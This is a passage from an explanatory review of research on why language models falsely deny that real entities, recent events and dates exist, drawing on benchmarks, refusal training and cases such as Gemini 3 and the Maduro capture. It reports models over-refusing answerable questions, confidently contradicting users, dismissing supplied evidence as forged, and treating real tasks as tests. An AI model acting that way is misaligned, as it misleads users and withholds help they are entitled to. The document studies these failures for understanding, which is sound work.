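A model that maximised its score would therefore say "no" whenever p was above 50%. In the earlier example of a model that recognises half of all real things, p for an unfamiliar name was 67% when half the names were real, so the best guess was "no". When 90% of the names were real, p was only 18%, so the best guess was "yes". This kind of grading discourages abstention, but whether the model should guess "yes" or "no" depends on how many of the names it is asked about are real.

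When a question presupposes that something exists, a guess can score better than a denial. If a user asks which month a real fair is held, denying that the fair exists is always wrong, while a random month has a one-in-twelve chance of being right. Most factual benchmarks ask only about real things, so training a model to do well on them should encourage fabrication more than denial.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. If a model assigns a 67% probability to the fair not existing, its expected score for answering "no" is 0.67 − 0.33 × 9, or about −2.3 points, so it would score better by abstaining. The AA-Omniscience benchmark deducts one point for an error, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5.

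### Training models to refuse

Developers can also teach a model to abstain by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes a common method called R-Tuning, in which the developer first finds questions that the model answers incorrectly, then trains it to reply to them with a refusal such as "I don't know".

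In *R-Tuning* (2023), LLaMA-7B refused 99% of questions about invented concepts after training with the paper's method, compared with 21% after ordinary fine-tuning. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses the same invented concepts but adds an equal number of answerable questions, which shows whether a model refuses too often.

Fine-tuning a model to say "I don't know" often makes it refuse questions it could answer. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) identifies two causes. First, the model may represent two questions in nearly the same way, while the training data give an answer for one and "I don't know" for the other. The model may then refuse both. Second, fine-tuning changes what the model can recall, so it may become able to answer a question whose response in the training data is still "I don't know".

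If a model represents a rare entity, such as a little-known real festival, in much the same way as festivals it has no information on, training it to refuse questions about those festivals may make it refuse questions about the real one too.

Refusal training also seems to work better for unfamiliar subjects than for wrong answers in general. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes errors that draw on a model's associations with the subject from errors that don't. A model trained to refuse only on errors that don't draw on these associations refused on just 28% of those that do. This fits the evidence that refusal is linked to an internal signal of familiarity. A model trained this way could still make confident mistakes about famous people, even if it is cautious about obscure ones.

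These methods train a model to abstain, not to deny that something exists. The danger arises when the same model is used as a checker that must output "real" or "not real". It then cannot abstain, and the results of Song and colleagues suggest that it may often choose "not real". None of these studies tested this directly.

### Changing the answer by supplying information

When a false "no" comes from missing knowledge, a relevant document may be enough to correct it. Qwen answered "no" when Song and colleagues asked whether Jan Francis played Penny in the British sitcom *Just Good Friends*, but answered "yes" after they added a passage about the programme.

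An earlier study suggests that models yield most readily on subjects they know little about. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, tested the Pythia models, an older open family whose training text is public. They asked about 122 kinds of fact, using 50 real and 50 invented entities for each, and put different sentences before the questions. Some of these were false, such as a statement that the capital of Slovenia is Oz. They defined an entity's susceptibility as

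susceptibility = H(answer) − H(answer | context)

where H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the answer is. The score is zero if the added sentences have no effect and rises as they determine more of the answer.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter version, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of fact when the question was open, and for 61 when it asked for "yes" or "no". Susceptibility also fell as the entity and the answer appeared together more often in the training text, though the correlation was only −0.23. The smallest model (70 million parameters) showed no significant difference between real and invented entities, perhaps because it had learned too little about either.

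By this evidence, a false denial about something obscure should often be easier to correct than an error about something famous. The parish website's page on the Ostrey Herring Fair might be enough to correct a model's denial that the fair exists. But susceptibility measures how far an answer moves, whether or not it moves towards the truth, so a user who mistakenly claims that the fair is made up may sway the model just as easily.

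## What models say about common, rare and invented things

Jung and Gonen built PhantomBench to measure how often language models make up information about things that do not exist. They also asked some of the same models about real things, both common and rare, which provides the best available comparison between rare and invented things. The models responded to rare things in much the same way as invented ones. This suggests that they deny that some rare things exist, but the study does not show how often, because Jung and Gonen scored "there is no such thing" and "I don't know" as the same response.

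### Inventing 62,411 names

PhantomBench contains 36,901 terms, most of them medical, and 25,510 names of events, creative works and places. Jung and Gonen invented each term by replacing half the words of a real one, sometimes with a blend of two other words. For example, "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", which joins parts of "enteric" and "macromolecule". They invented event names by attaching an uncommon phrase to a common pattern, as in "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" and "Dock Hill miners' strike".

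Jung and Gonen started with 109,573 candidate names and discarded 31,001 that had an exact match in the 3.4 billion documents of the Dolma corpus. Of the discarded names, 3,402 had only one match, so many of them might have passed as nonexistent if the corpus had been a little smaller. The labels therefore depend on the closed-world assumption that a name missing from the corpus does not exist. Jung and Gonen argue that real terms and events usually leave some trace in so large a corpus. But Dolma ends in 2023, and a web search flagged 4.6% of sampled names as existing. Another check found 6.9% of the sample in Dolma under a slightly different wording, although some of those variants meant something else.

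If a model says that a flagged thing does not exist, the benchmark gives the model credit, even though the thing may exist.

Two English speakers rated some of the names for plausibility and specificity. They rated the invented terms about the same as rare real ones, but the invented entities averaged 2.6 out of 5 for specificity, compared with 3.6 for rare real entities. A model could therefore tell that some of the events were invented because their names were vague.

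### Asking whether a thing exists and asking what it is

Jung and Gonen asked models whether each thing exists, what it means or refers to, when it began or took place, and where. Another model then judged whether they had abstained in each reply. The table shows the fabrication rate, which is the share of replies in which they did not abstain. For questions about whether something exists, a plain "yes" counts as a fabrication. The averages for dates and places are calculated from the published figures.

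| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% | 50.5% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 83.5% |
| Average | 16.2% | 33.4% | 22.0% | 28.7% |

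On average, the models were twice as likely to explain what an invented thing was as to confirm that it existed. Gemma 3 12B raises both averages considerably, but every model in the table explained invented things more often than it confirmed that they existed.

Jung and Gonen attribute the gap to presupposition, since a question about meaning presupposes that there is something to explain. This can't be the whole explanation, because questions about dates and places also presuppose that the thing exists, and Llama 3.1 8B fabricated less often on those than when asked directly about existence. How easily a model can guess an answer probably matters too. It can piece together a meaning for "urodynamic carotid stenosis" from the individual words, but not a date. Jung and Gonen make a similar point about other loosely constrained questions, such as what a term's main advantages are.

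*Shared Imagination* (2024) reports a similar gap for concepts that language models had made up. When asked directly whether a paragraph described a real concept, models often answered no. But when answering a multiple-choice question about the same kind of paragraph, they were much less likely to choose an option that the concept did not exist.

A model is therefore probably more likely to deny that the Ostrey Herring Fair exists if asked whether it is a real event than if asked what it is.

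A reply that correctly doubts an invented thing can still contain fabrications. Jung and Gonen examined 64 abstaining replies and found that 23 made specific claims about related things, and 11 of those contained errors. When they asked about a "Delta Air train crash", for example, Mistral 7B replied that this was not a widely known incident, then described a collision involving a shuttle train at Los Angeles airport.

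### Size, reasoning and specialist training

Larger models were not consistently better at recognising invented things. When Jung and Gonen asked the Qwen 3 models where invented events had taken place, the fabrication rate fell from 33% for the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to 16% for the 14-billion-parameter model, then rose to 43% for the 32-billion-parameter model. In the Llama family, it rose from 4% for an 8-billion-parameter model to 36% for a 70-billion-parameter model.

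The smaller Llama model that Jung and Gonen tested is version 3.1 and the larger is version 3.3, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of version. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested both versions at 70 billion parameters on a different set of invented names. Llama 3.3 gave information on 41% of the names and Llama 3.1 on 24%, so some of the increase that Jung and Gonen observed probably comes from changes in training. Within Llama 3.1, the rate was 13% at 8 billion parameters, 24% at 70 billion and 7% at 405 billion.

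Models trained to reason before answering showed the widest gap between recognising that something was invented and answering accordingly. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, confirmed the existence of only 4–5% of invented things, but explained the meaning of 55–62% of them and gave a location for 73–80%. Its rates were lower at the medium setting, but there it often ran out of space before answering. It finished only a quarter of the questions about where a term came from, and those may not be typical.

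Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench from 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. These include maths problems with missing information, questions with false premises, and matters of opinion. One dataset, ALCUNA, uses artificial entities. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They often expressed uncertainty while reasoning, then gave a definite answer anyway. The researchers suspect that the training rewards definite answers too heavily. They also found that size made almost no difference to abstention across the Llama models.

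This evidence doesn't show that reasoning stops models from denying that real things exist. The negative bias that Song and colleagues measured tended to grow when they asked models to reason step by step. Because "no" is also a definite answer to a yes/no question, a tendency to commit to an answer could produce either fabrications or false denials, depending on the question.

Specialist training had mixed effects in PhantomBench. MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, fabricated on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model. But the medical model BioMistral fabricated more often than its general counterpart (76% against 67%), and so did the legal model SaulLM (90% against 64%).

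Gemini 3.6 Flash, the most recent model that Jung and Gonen tested, had no search tool. It confirmed the existence of 6% of invented terms and 9% of invented entities, but explained 42% of the terms and 31% of the entities. Jung and Gonen note that consumer chatbots now often search the web first, and that finding no results helps them abstain when asked about invented things. They also warn that searches in languages other than English may return too little about real things, leading models to abstain on those too.

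### Rare real things and invented ones

To compare inventions with real things, Jung and Gonen counted how often real terms and entities appeared in Dolma. They classed those with at least 500 matches as common and those with no more than 15 as rare, and used roughly 2,000 of each. They then asked eight models the same four kinds of question. One of the models, OLMo 7B, was trained on this version of Dolma, so the counts describe its own training text, but they are only a stand-in for the training text of the other seven.

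For each of the 64 combinations of eight models, four kinds of question and two kinds of name, Jung and Gonen calculated how often the model abstained on invented, rare and common things. Combinations with high abstention rates on invented things usually had high rates on rare things too, with a correlation of 0.777. The correlation between the rates for invented and common things was only 0.306.

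The correlation doesn't show that the rates were equal, because it could be just as high if models abstained half as often on rare things as on invented ones. The contrast with common things may also be exaggerated. Most of the models seldom abstained on common things, so that rate had little room to vary with anything else.

Jung and Gonen also compared how the models abstained. They had another model sort the abstaining replies into five categories, according to whether the reply mainly

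- expressed uncertainty or a lack of knowledge;
- suggested a similar name that the user might have meant;
- asked for more context;
- guessed at a meaning from the parts of the name;
- declined to give the requested detail but assumed that the thing exists.

To compare two sets of replies, they used the total variation distance

TVD = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

where pₖ and qₖ are the shares of category k in the two sets. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the sets have no category in common. The median distance between invented and rare things was 0.09, which means that changing the category of 9% of the replies would make the two sets match. The median distance was 0.43 between invented and common things, and 0.42 between rare and common ones. All eight models showed this pattern, including OLMo, with distances of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.32.

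When models abstained, their replies more often implied that the thing existed if it was common than if it was rare or invented. For instance, a model might reply that a scientific term has no particular place of origin. The sorting of replies into categories is only moderately reliable, because human annotators often disagreed about the categories, and the judge agreed with them about as often as they agreed with one another.

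Rarity can also reduce how many facts a model gives about an entity it recognises. Giordano and Razniewski sampled 200 entities from each of three popularity bands, based on how many statements Wikidata has about them. GPT-5.4 gave 39% of the expected facts for the most popular entities and about 24% for the least popular, but the share of its statements that were correct fell only from 79% to 76%. DeepSeek V3.2 also became much less accurate, with 63% of its statements correct for the most popular band and 51% for the least popular.

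### Why the comparison does not measure false denial

If a model responds to a rare real festival as it would to an invented one, it will probably deny that some real festivals exist. PhantomBench can't show how many, because its judge counts admissions of ignorance, suggestions of another name and denials as abstentions. The distinction between these responses matters much less for an invented festival, which is presumably why Jung and Gonen did not base their scoring on it.

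The five finer categories don't separate denials either. The uncertainty category includes both "I don't have information about this" and "I am not sure if this exists", and no category covers a flat statement that something does not exist. The published instructions also tell the judge that the question concerns a nonexistent term. If Jung and Gonen used the same instructions for questions about real things, some labels could be biased.

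Answers to direct questions about existence would give the closest estimate of how often models falsely deny that something exists. On average, the six models in the table failed to confirm 84% of the invented names. If they treated rare real names the same way, they would fail to confirm 84% of those too, though some replies would only express doubt. The true figure is probably lower, because the models may have learned something about a name with 15 matches. The rate for an event with only two sources, like the Ostrey Herring Fair, would be closer to the rate for invented names.

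### The trade-off between accepting inventions and rejecting real things

In PhantomBench, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B abstained most often on invented things, but they also abstained on common things more than most other models did. Jung and Gonen conclude that part of these models' success may come from a general tendency to abstain.

HalluLens reports figures for 13 models from 2024 that can be used to compare the two errors. For real things, Bang and colleagues generated 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia articles, such as who played the flute on "Living in the Material World". For invented things, they recombined the names of species and medicines, and had language models make up businesses, events and products. They checked the recombined names against databases and the model-generated ones with a web search.

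The table shows six of the models. The last column gives the multiplier from the Bayesian rule for unfamiliar names. Here, the multiplier is the share of invented things about which the model gave no information, divided by the share of questions about real things that it declined to answer.

| Model | Declined questions about real things | Gave information about invented things | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
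| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 13% | 1.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 64% | 40% | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 7% | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 41% | 3.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 86% | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 42% | 14 |

Models that declined more questions about real things generally accepted fewer invented things (rank correlation −0.82 across all 13 models). Eight models accepted invented things more often than they declined questions about real ones, while the three Llama 3.1 models and the two Claude 3 models did the opposite.

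A refusal is most informative from a model that seldom refuses. If 90% of the names users ask about are real, a refusal from GPT-4o raises the probability that a thing is invented from 10% to about 61%. A refusal from Llama 3.1 8B leaves it at about 10%, because that model refuses questions about real things almost as often as questions about invented ones. Llama 3.1 8B would still rank far above GPT-4o on a test with only invented names.

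These multipliers are rough and probably too low for the cautious models. The questions about real things asked for a particular detail, while those about invented things asked for a general description. A model might recognise an album but be unable to name its flute player.

Some models also do better than others on both measures, despite the trade-off. GPT-4o did better than Mistral 7B, and Llama 3.1 405B did better than Llama 3.1 8B. On *KGHaluBench*, which asks only about real entities, Llama 3.1 8B abstained much more often than Gemma 2 9B but described the same share of entities correctly, 38.8%. Llama described 30% wrongly and abstained on the other 31%, while Gemma described 59% wrongly and abstained on less than 3%.

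The same model can decline many questions about real entities and still give information about invented ones. GPT-OSS 20B declined 56% of the KGHaluBench questions, all of which were about real entities. In PhantomBench, it gave information about most of the invented things when the question presupposed that they existed. The comparison is loose because the two benchmarks have differently worded questions and may have used different reasoning settings.

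A model can score perfectly on invented things in a category by refusing all questions about that category. The two Gemma 2 models accepted none of the invented medicines in HalluLens as real, because they refused to give information about any medicine, real or invented. But they accepted at least 70% of the invented animals, plants and bacteria.

Kirichenko and colleagues found little sign of excessive caution in AbstentionBench, since the questions models declined were usually ones they should not have answered. But many of the answerable questions are maths problems or come with a passage to read, so they don't test whether a model abstains on rare entities it can't recall. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models tested in AbstentionBench, declined 83% of the Wikipedia questions in HalluLens.

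Models fail in different ways on less common topics. Bang and colleagues divided their Wikipedia articles into ten groups by how central each one is in the network of links between pages, which they used as a stand-in for how often its content appears in training text. The Llama and Claude models declined more questions about the least central articles. GPT-4o rarely declined questions in any group but gave more wrong answers about the least central articles. Sun and colleagues found a similar split between models that say "unsure" about obscure entities and models that guess.

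In HalluLens, Bang and colleagues don't count an attempt to correct the question as a refusal if the question is about something real. If a model replies that a real album does not exist, HalluLens should therefore count the reply as a wrong answer, while PhantomBench would count it as an abstention. Neither benchmark reports denials separately.

### Invented businesses in famous and obscure places

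Bang and colleagues also tested whether a place's fame affects how models respond to an invented business or event there, such as a bookstore called Storyhouse in Hong Kong. They sorted cities and countries into three groups by how often their names appear in digitised books.

Bang and colleagues contradict themselves about this result. The main text says that models accepted the fewest inventions in places of medium frequency, while the appendix says that they accepted the most there. Both give the same explanation, which fits only the appendix's version. Bang and colleagues suggest that a model can detect when it has little information about an obscure place, and has enough information about a famous one to detect something that doesn't belong. For places in between, they suggest, it is less certain what information it has and more likely to make something up.

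If that explanation is right, models reject unfamiliar names most readily in very obscure and very famous places. Rejecting them in famous places could lead models to deny that real businesses exist. A model may have learned a great deal about Hong Kong, but few texts mention any given small bookshop there, so a real shop that opened last year would be as unfamiliar to the model as Storyhouse. However, the experiment measured only the frequency of the place name and didn't include any real businesses.

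### Explicit denials of real things

No published study seems to plot how often models explicitly deny that a real entity exists against how often that entity appears in training text. Jung and Gonen have most of what such a study would need, including corpus counts and replies about rare and common things. They would still have to label denials separately from other abstentions and report the results for each range of counts.

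Two recent studies asked models directly whether things were real, though neither sorted them by frequency. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) started with 156 entities and kept only those that Llama 3.3 70B correctly classified as real or not real. The model misclassified only five, four of them made-up things and one a fictional character or object. It classified all of the roughly 50 real entities correctly.

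*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compared the probabilities that models gave to the words "real" and "fictional" for 96 entities. The average probability of "real" for the real entities was between 0.946 and 0.963 for every model, even after training on documents about things that do not exist. These results suggest that models rarely deny the kinds of things that researchers choose for such tests, but they are weak evidence about rare entities, because researchers choosing real examples by hand will mostly think of reasonably well-documented things.

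An older study found explicit denials in a larger and less selective sample. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models about randomly chosen US federal court cases, including whether each case existed. GPT-4 and Llama 2 tended to deny that cases existed, whether real or invented, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 tended to say that both kinds existed.

Dahl and colleagues found that, across all their questions, models did better on prominent cases and on cases from more prominent courts. This fits the idea that models are more likely to deny that obscure cases exist, but a model that denies nearly everything will deny well-known cases too.

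## Why recent events and products are denied

A language model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Anything that happens later is as poorly covered in the data as an obscure entity, however famous it becomes. Films and products released shortly before the cutoff are also underrepresented, because people go on writing about them for years. A developer who collects text a month after a release gets only the first month's worth.

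Suppose a developer stops collecting text at the end of December 2025. People write 400 documents about a successful film in the month of its release, 200 in each of the next eleven months, and 100 a month for two years after that, for a total of 5,000 in three years. The table uses invented counts to compare four things that all become equally well documented.

| Item | Released | Documents by the cutoff | Documents three years after release |
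|---|---|---|---|
| Film | January 2023 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Film | December 2025 | 400 | 5,000 |
| Research method, ignored at first | December 2025 | 5 | 5,000 |
| Film, announced in advance | January 2026 | 20 | 5,000 |

Someone asking about these in 2029 will think all four are about equally famous. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. At that rate, the model would do about 11 points worse on the December 2025 film than on the 2023 film, and 30 points worse on the research method. More documents cover the January 2026 film than the method, but they all describe the film as upcoming, so the model may reply that it has not come out.

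This probably affects news events less than it affects papers and products, because people seem to write most of the text about an event when attention to it peaks, as Li and Shi suggest. An earthquake a month before the cutoff may therefore be well covered, while a paper from the same month has hardly been cited.

The Bayesian rule for unfamiliar names also gives wrong answers if a model assumes it would recognise things from after its training cutoff as often as older ones. The rule gave an unfamiliar machine-learning method a 58% chance of not existing. For a method said to have been published last month, that chance should stay near the initial 10%, because the model would have almost no chance of recognising the method even if it were real.

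### Stated and effective cutoffs

Developers usually publish a single cutoff date, but the effective cutoff, the date at which a model's knowledge runs out in practice, can be much earlier. *Dated Data* (Cheng and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure the effective cutoff using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. According to *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), *Dated Data* found large gaps between stated and effective cutoffs and attributed them to the large amount of outdated material in recent collections of web pages and to developers' failure to remove duplicates from the training text. The method needs access to a model's probabilities, so it can't be used on most commercial models.

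The method used by Pęzik and colleagues requires only a model's answers. From about 80,000 news items published from 2021 to 2025, they took widely reported stories and had a language model draft about 8,400 questions. They then selected by hand 1,713 questions, about seven for each week, whose answers nobody could have known before the news broke. One question was who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. Each model tested had to answer briefly or write "I don't know", and another model scored the answers from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one.

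With the scores in order of date, an algorithm looks for changepoints, the dates at which the average score shifts. In the usual form of this method, it chooses the breaks that minimise

Σ (score − average of its segment)² + β × (number of breaks)

where β is a penalty that stops the algorithm from adding a break for every small wobble. Suppose a model averages 1.6 for four weeks and 0.2 for the next four. Without a break, the overall average is 0.9 and the squared differences add up to 3.92. With a break in the middle, they add up to zero, so the algorithm adds the break if β is below 3.92.

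| Model | Cutoff according to the developer | Cutoff according to the model | Detected breaks | Refusals after the last break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
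| GPT-OSS 120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 | 13% |

Models often misstate their own cutoffs. In the full results, 23 models have a cutoff date from both the developer and the model itself. Seventeen gave an earlier date than their developer did, and none gave a later one. One possible reason is that the training data covers the last months before a cutoff so thinly that models learn little about them. Pęzik and colleagues also suggest that the developer of GPT-OSS may have trained it to make cautious claims about its knowledge.

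### Why some models have several cutoffs

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. Pęzik and colleagues think such a pattern may reflect training in stages, with a large first stage that ended in early 2023 and a later one on a smaller amount of newer text. If so, the stated cutoff of January 2025 obscures nearly two years of patchy coverage, and the model is more likely to fail to recognize real events from that period.

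At least eleven models from nine developers have their first break in the same eight days of February 2023. So many companies are unlikely to have ended a stage of training in the same week, so the breaks may have another cause. The models may have learned from a common source of web text that had less coverage after that date, or the later questions may be harder. The later questions were still answerable, because Grok 4 scored steadily from 2021 until late 2024. The algorithm also fits flat segments to the scores, so it would show a gradual decline in coverage as one or more sudden drops.

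### Refusing, or answering from the old state of the world

After the last break, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95% of the questions, while Gemma 3 4B refused only 13% and got most of the rest wrong. Both models were told they could write "I don't know", so they may refuse less in ordinary use.

Further training can change how a model responds to questions about recent events. Mistral's own version of Mistral Small 3.2 attempted only 15 questions about events in 2025 and got them all wrong. A version with additional pretraining scored zero on 81% of 252 questions about events after its cutoff and gave fully correct answers to 8%.

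Some of the wrong answers are denials. The boxer George Foreman died on 21 March 2025. Pęzik and colleagues describe how a model asked for the date of his death might reply that he "is still alive as of 2025". This reply contradicts the question, but it is to be expected from a model whose training text always described Foreman as living. The researchers warn that the automated judge might give it a high score because it sounds reasonable.

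An outdated answer can also do harm without denying anything. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B about lead in factory workers' blood, its reply used older American limits and omitted the stricter limit the European Union had set in February 2024. The reply gave no indication that its information might be out of date.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

On 17 November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. The model's training text ended around the start of 2025, and it insisted that the year was still 2024. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, Karpathy gave it news articles, images and Google search results. The model replied that he was trying to trick it with AI-generated material, and listed supposed signs of forgery in the images.

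Karpathy then noticed that he had not turned on the model's search tool. Once he did, the model looked up the same headlines he had shown it, accepted the date and apologised. This is one person's account of one conversation, so it doesn't show how often Gemini 3 behaved this way or whether search would always have corrected it.

*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a newsletter article, reports similar behaviour. When its writer asked Gemini 3 to edit an article about recent AI news, the summary of the model's reasoning included a plan to treat the text as a "purely fictional scenario" set in 2025. The model also treated GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, as imaginary. A model's own name is often newer than most of its training text, too. In another conversation, the writer asked for recent news and then whether this was a test, and the model's reasoning included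 a denial that Gemini 3 itself existed.

The pattern is older than Gemini 3. In the spring of 2025, a programmer posted *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* on Google's developer forum after the model said that dates in 2025 were probably due to a fault in the computer's clock. In *Time craziness from the past*, another user describes sending Gemini 2.5 a screenshot of a phone showing the date, which the model called hypothetical. These are all observations by individual users, and people are more likely to post about strange conversations than ordinary ones.

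### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. A few hours later, a reporter asked the free default versions of four AI services why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* gives their answers.

| Service | Answer | Search |
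|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | Confirmed the attack and cited 15 sources | Used |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Began by saying that this had not happened as of its cutoff, then confirmed it | Used after the first sentences |
| ChatGPT | "That didn't happen" | Apparently not used |
| Perplexity | Denied it and said that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" | Unclear |

The question presupposed that the attack had taken place, so ChatGPT and Perplexity contradicted the user by denying it. ChatGPT blamed the supposed mistake on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media, and Perplexity suggested it came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Claude's first sentences were also close to a denial, but they mentioned its training cutoff, and Claude corrected them after a search.

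WIRED called the denials expected behaviour, since the version of ChatGPT it tested had a cutoff of September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) disagrees. Its researchers put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January and got a correct answer based on a web search. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so they concluded that the system had failed to start a search the first time. However, there was far more news to find by 5 January, and OpenAI may have changed something after the report. Services like ChatGPT decide automatically whether to search, which costs money and takes time, and their developers don't disclose how they make that decision.

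Perplexity's explanation suggests that automatic routing can cause a denial. A spokesperson told WIRED that the system had classified the question as "likely fraud" and sent it to a weaker model. In that case, the service put less effort into checking the question because it sounded unlikely, although checking matters most when news is surprising.

CJR considers the denials a product defect because these companies advertise search as a way to keep answers current. It adds that a confident denial may persuade readers that somebody has manipulated them. Someone who had seen only a headline about Maduro could reasonably have read ChatGPT's reply as a fact-check.

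### Why an outdated picture resists correction

A model has no information about the Ostrey Herring Fair, but it may have learned from thousands of documents that Maduro is the president of Venezuela. News of his capture therefore contradicts something the model has learned well. Du and colleagues' findings about familiar entities suggest that a single web page is less likely to correct a denial of the capture than a denial of the fair.

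A well-known name may also make a model less likely to decline to answer, as it does in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If ChatGPT works similarly, the name "Maduro" would make it answer, and it would say what it had learned, that he held office. Nobody has tested this explanation on events after a model's training cutoff.

Bayes' rule shows how a model can reject good evidence. Suppose a model assigns a 1% probability to the year already being 2025, and a user pastes in articles whose contents are 20 times more likely if the articles are real than if they are fake. The odds that it is 2025 rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%, so "the articles are fake" is still the better guess. If the model fetches the same articles through a tool that the user doesn't control, that ratio might be 1,000 instead of 20. The odds then become 1,000:99, or about 91%. Language models don't explicitly do this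 calculation, but it fits what Karpathy saw. It also suggests that the main mistake was the 1% starting estimate, since people use models for months or years after the cutoff.

Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that if a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for example by stating that crabs are fictional, the model may revert to its training data. It advises developers to state that the supplied text is the only source of truth for the session. The warning concerns invented scenarios, but a model with an old cutoff can't easily distinguish them from recent news.

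### Whether models look for changes without being asked

A search tool helps only if the model uses it. In *BLINDTOCHANGE*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) tested whether models check for recent changes that a request does not mention. They used Wikidata to find 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office between February and June 2026, and wrote two kinds of question about each. The direct question for one death was "Is Tony Hoare, the British computer scientist, alive?" The indirect one was a request for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword for a new book. Hoare had died on 5 March, so a model that suggested him had missed the change.

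Because a model might leave Hoare out by chance, Phukan and colleagues kept an indirect question for a model only if that model recommended the person in all three of its answers with search turned off. They then turned search on and tested each model on up to 200 deaths and 200 departures. The table shows the share of answers about deaths that four models got right using their providers' own search tools.

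| Model | Direct, low reasoning effort | Indirect, low effort | Direct, high effort | Indirect, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0% | 57.5% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5% | 54.0% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.0% | 58.5% | 96.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 21.0% | 30.0% | 100% | 72.5% |

The direct questions come closest to measuring false denial, because a model that says a dead person is alive denies the death. At high effort, these four models almost never made this error, so a question that names the event, as the one about Maduro did, should get a correct answer from most models that search. Qwen3.7-Max failed 79% of the direct questions at low effort, but this figure includes expressions of uncertainty as well as wrong answers.

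Models were much more likely to miss a change when they weren't asked about it directly. Across the models with their own search tools, the median gap between direct and indirect questions about deaths was 40.5 percentage points at low effort and 27.5 at high effort. For departures from office, the gaps were 18.7 and 15.0 points. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models check officeholders more readily because turnover in office is routine.

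All the models were given the same search tool, and every query was recorded to find out why they failed. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and reasoning effort, the model had run no search or only unrelated ones in at least three-quarters of the failures on questions about deaths. Claude Opus 4.7 ran no search for 68% of these questions at low effort and 23% at high effort. When it searched at least twice, it was right nearly 80% of the time, about as often as other models. More reasoning helped almost entirely because it led models to search.

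Some models searched and still treated dead people as living. Asked to suggest an artist for a digital landscape commission, Qwen3.7-Max looked up David Hockney's iPad landscapes but didn't check whether he was alive. He had died that June. DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked whether Ed Iskenderian, an American hot-rod pioneer, was alive, but included "2025" in the query. It found articles about his 104th birthday and recommended him as a living legend, although he had died in February 2026. GLM-5.1 retrieved a report that the footballer Craig Morton had died and recommended him anyway.

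The test kept only questions for which each model had learned an outdated answer, so these percentages aren't error rates for ordinary requests. All the people in the test have Wikipedia articles. A model would have less outdated information to rely on for less well-known people, but a search might also find less about them.

Telling a model to verify everything would probably help, but a recommendation depends on many unstated facts, such as that the recommended person is alive. The model has to identify these facts before it can check them, and it also has to check every replacement it finds. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models should prioritize facts that are likely to have changed or that would invalidate the whole answer if wrong. They also recommend updating the weights more often, since a model trained on news of an illness or an approaching election may be more likely to check.

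### When search results disagree

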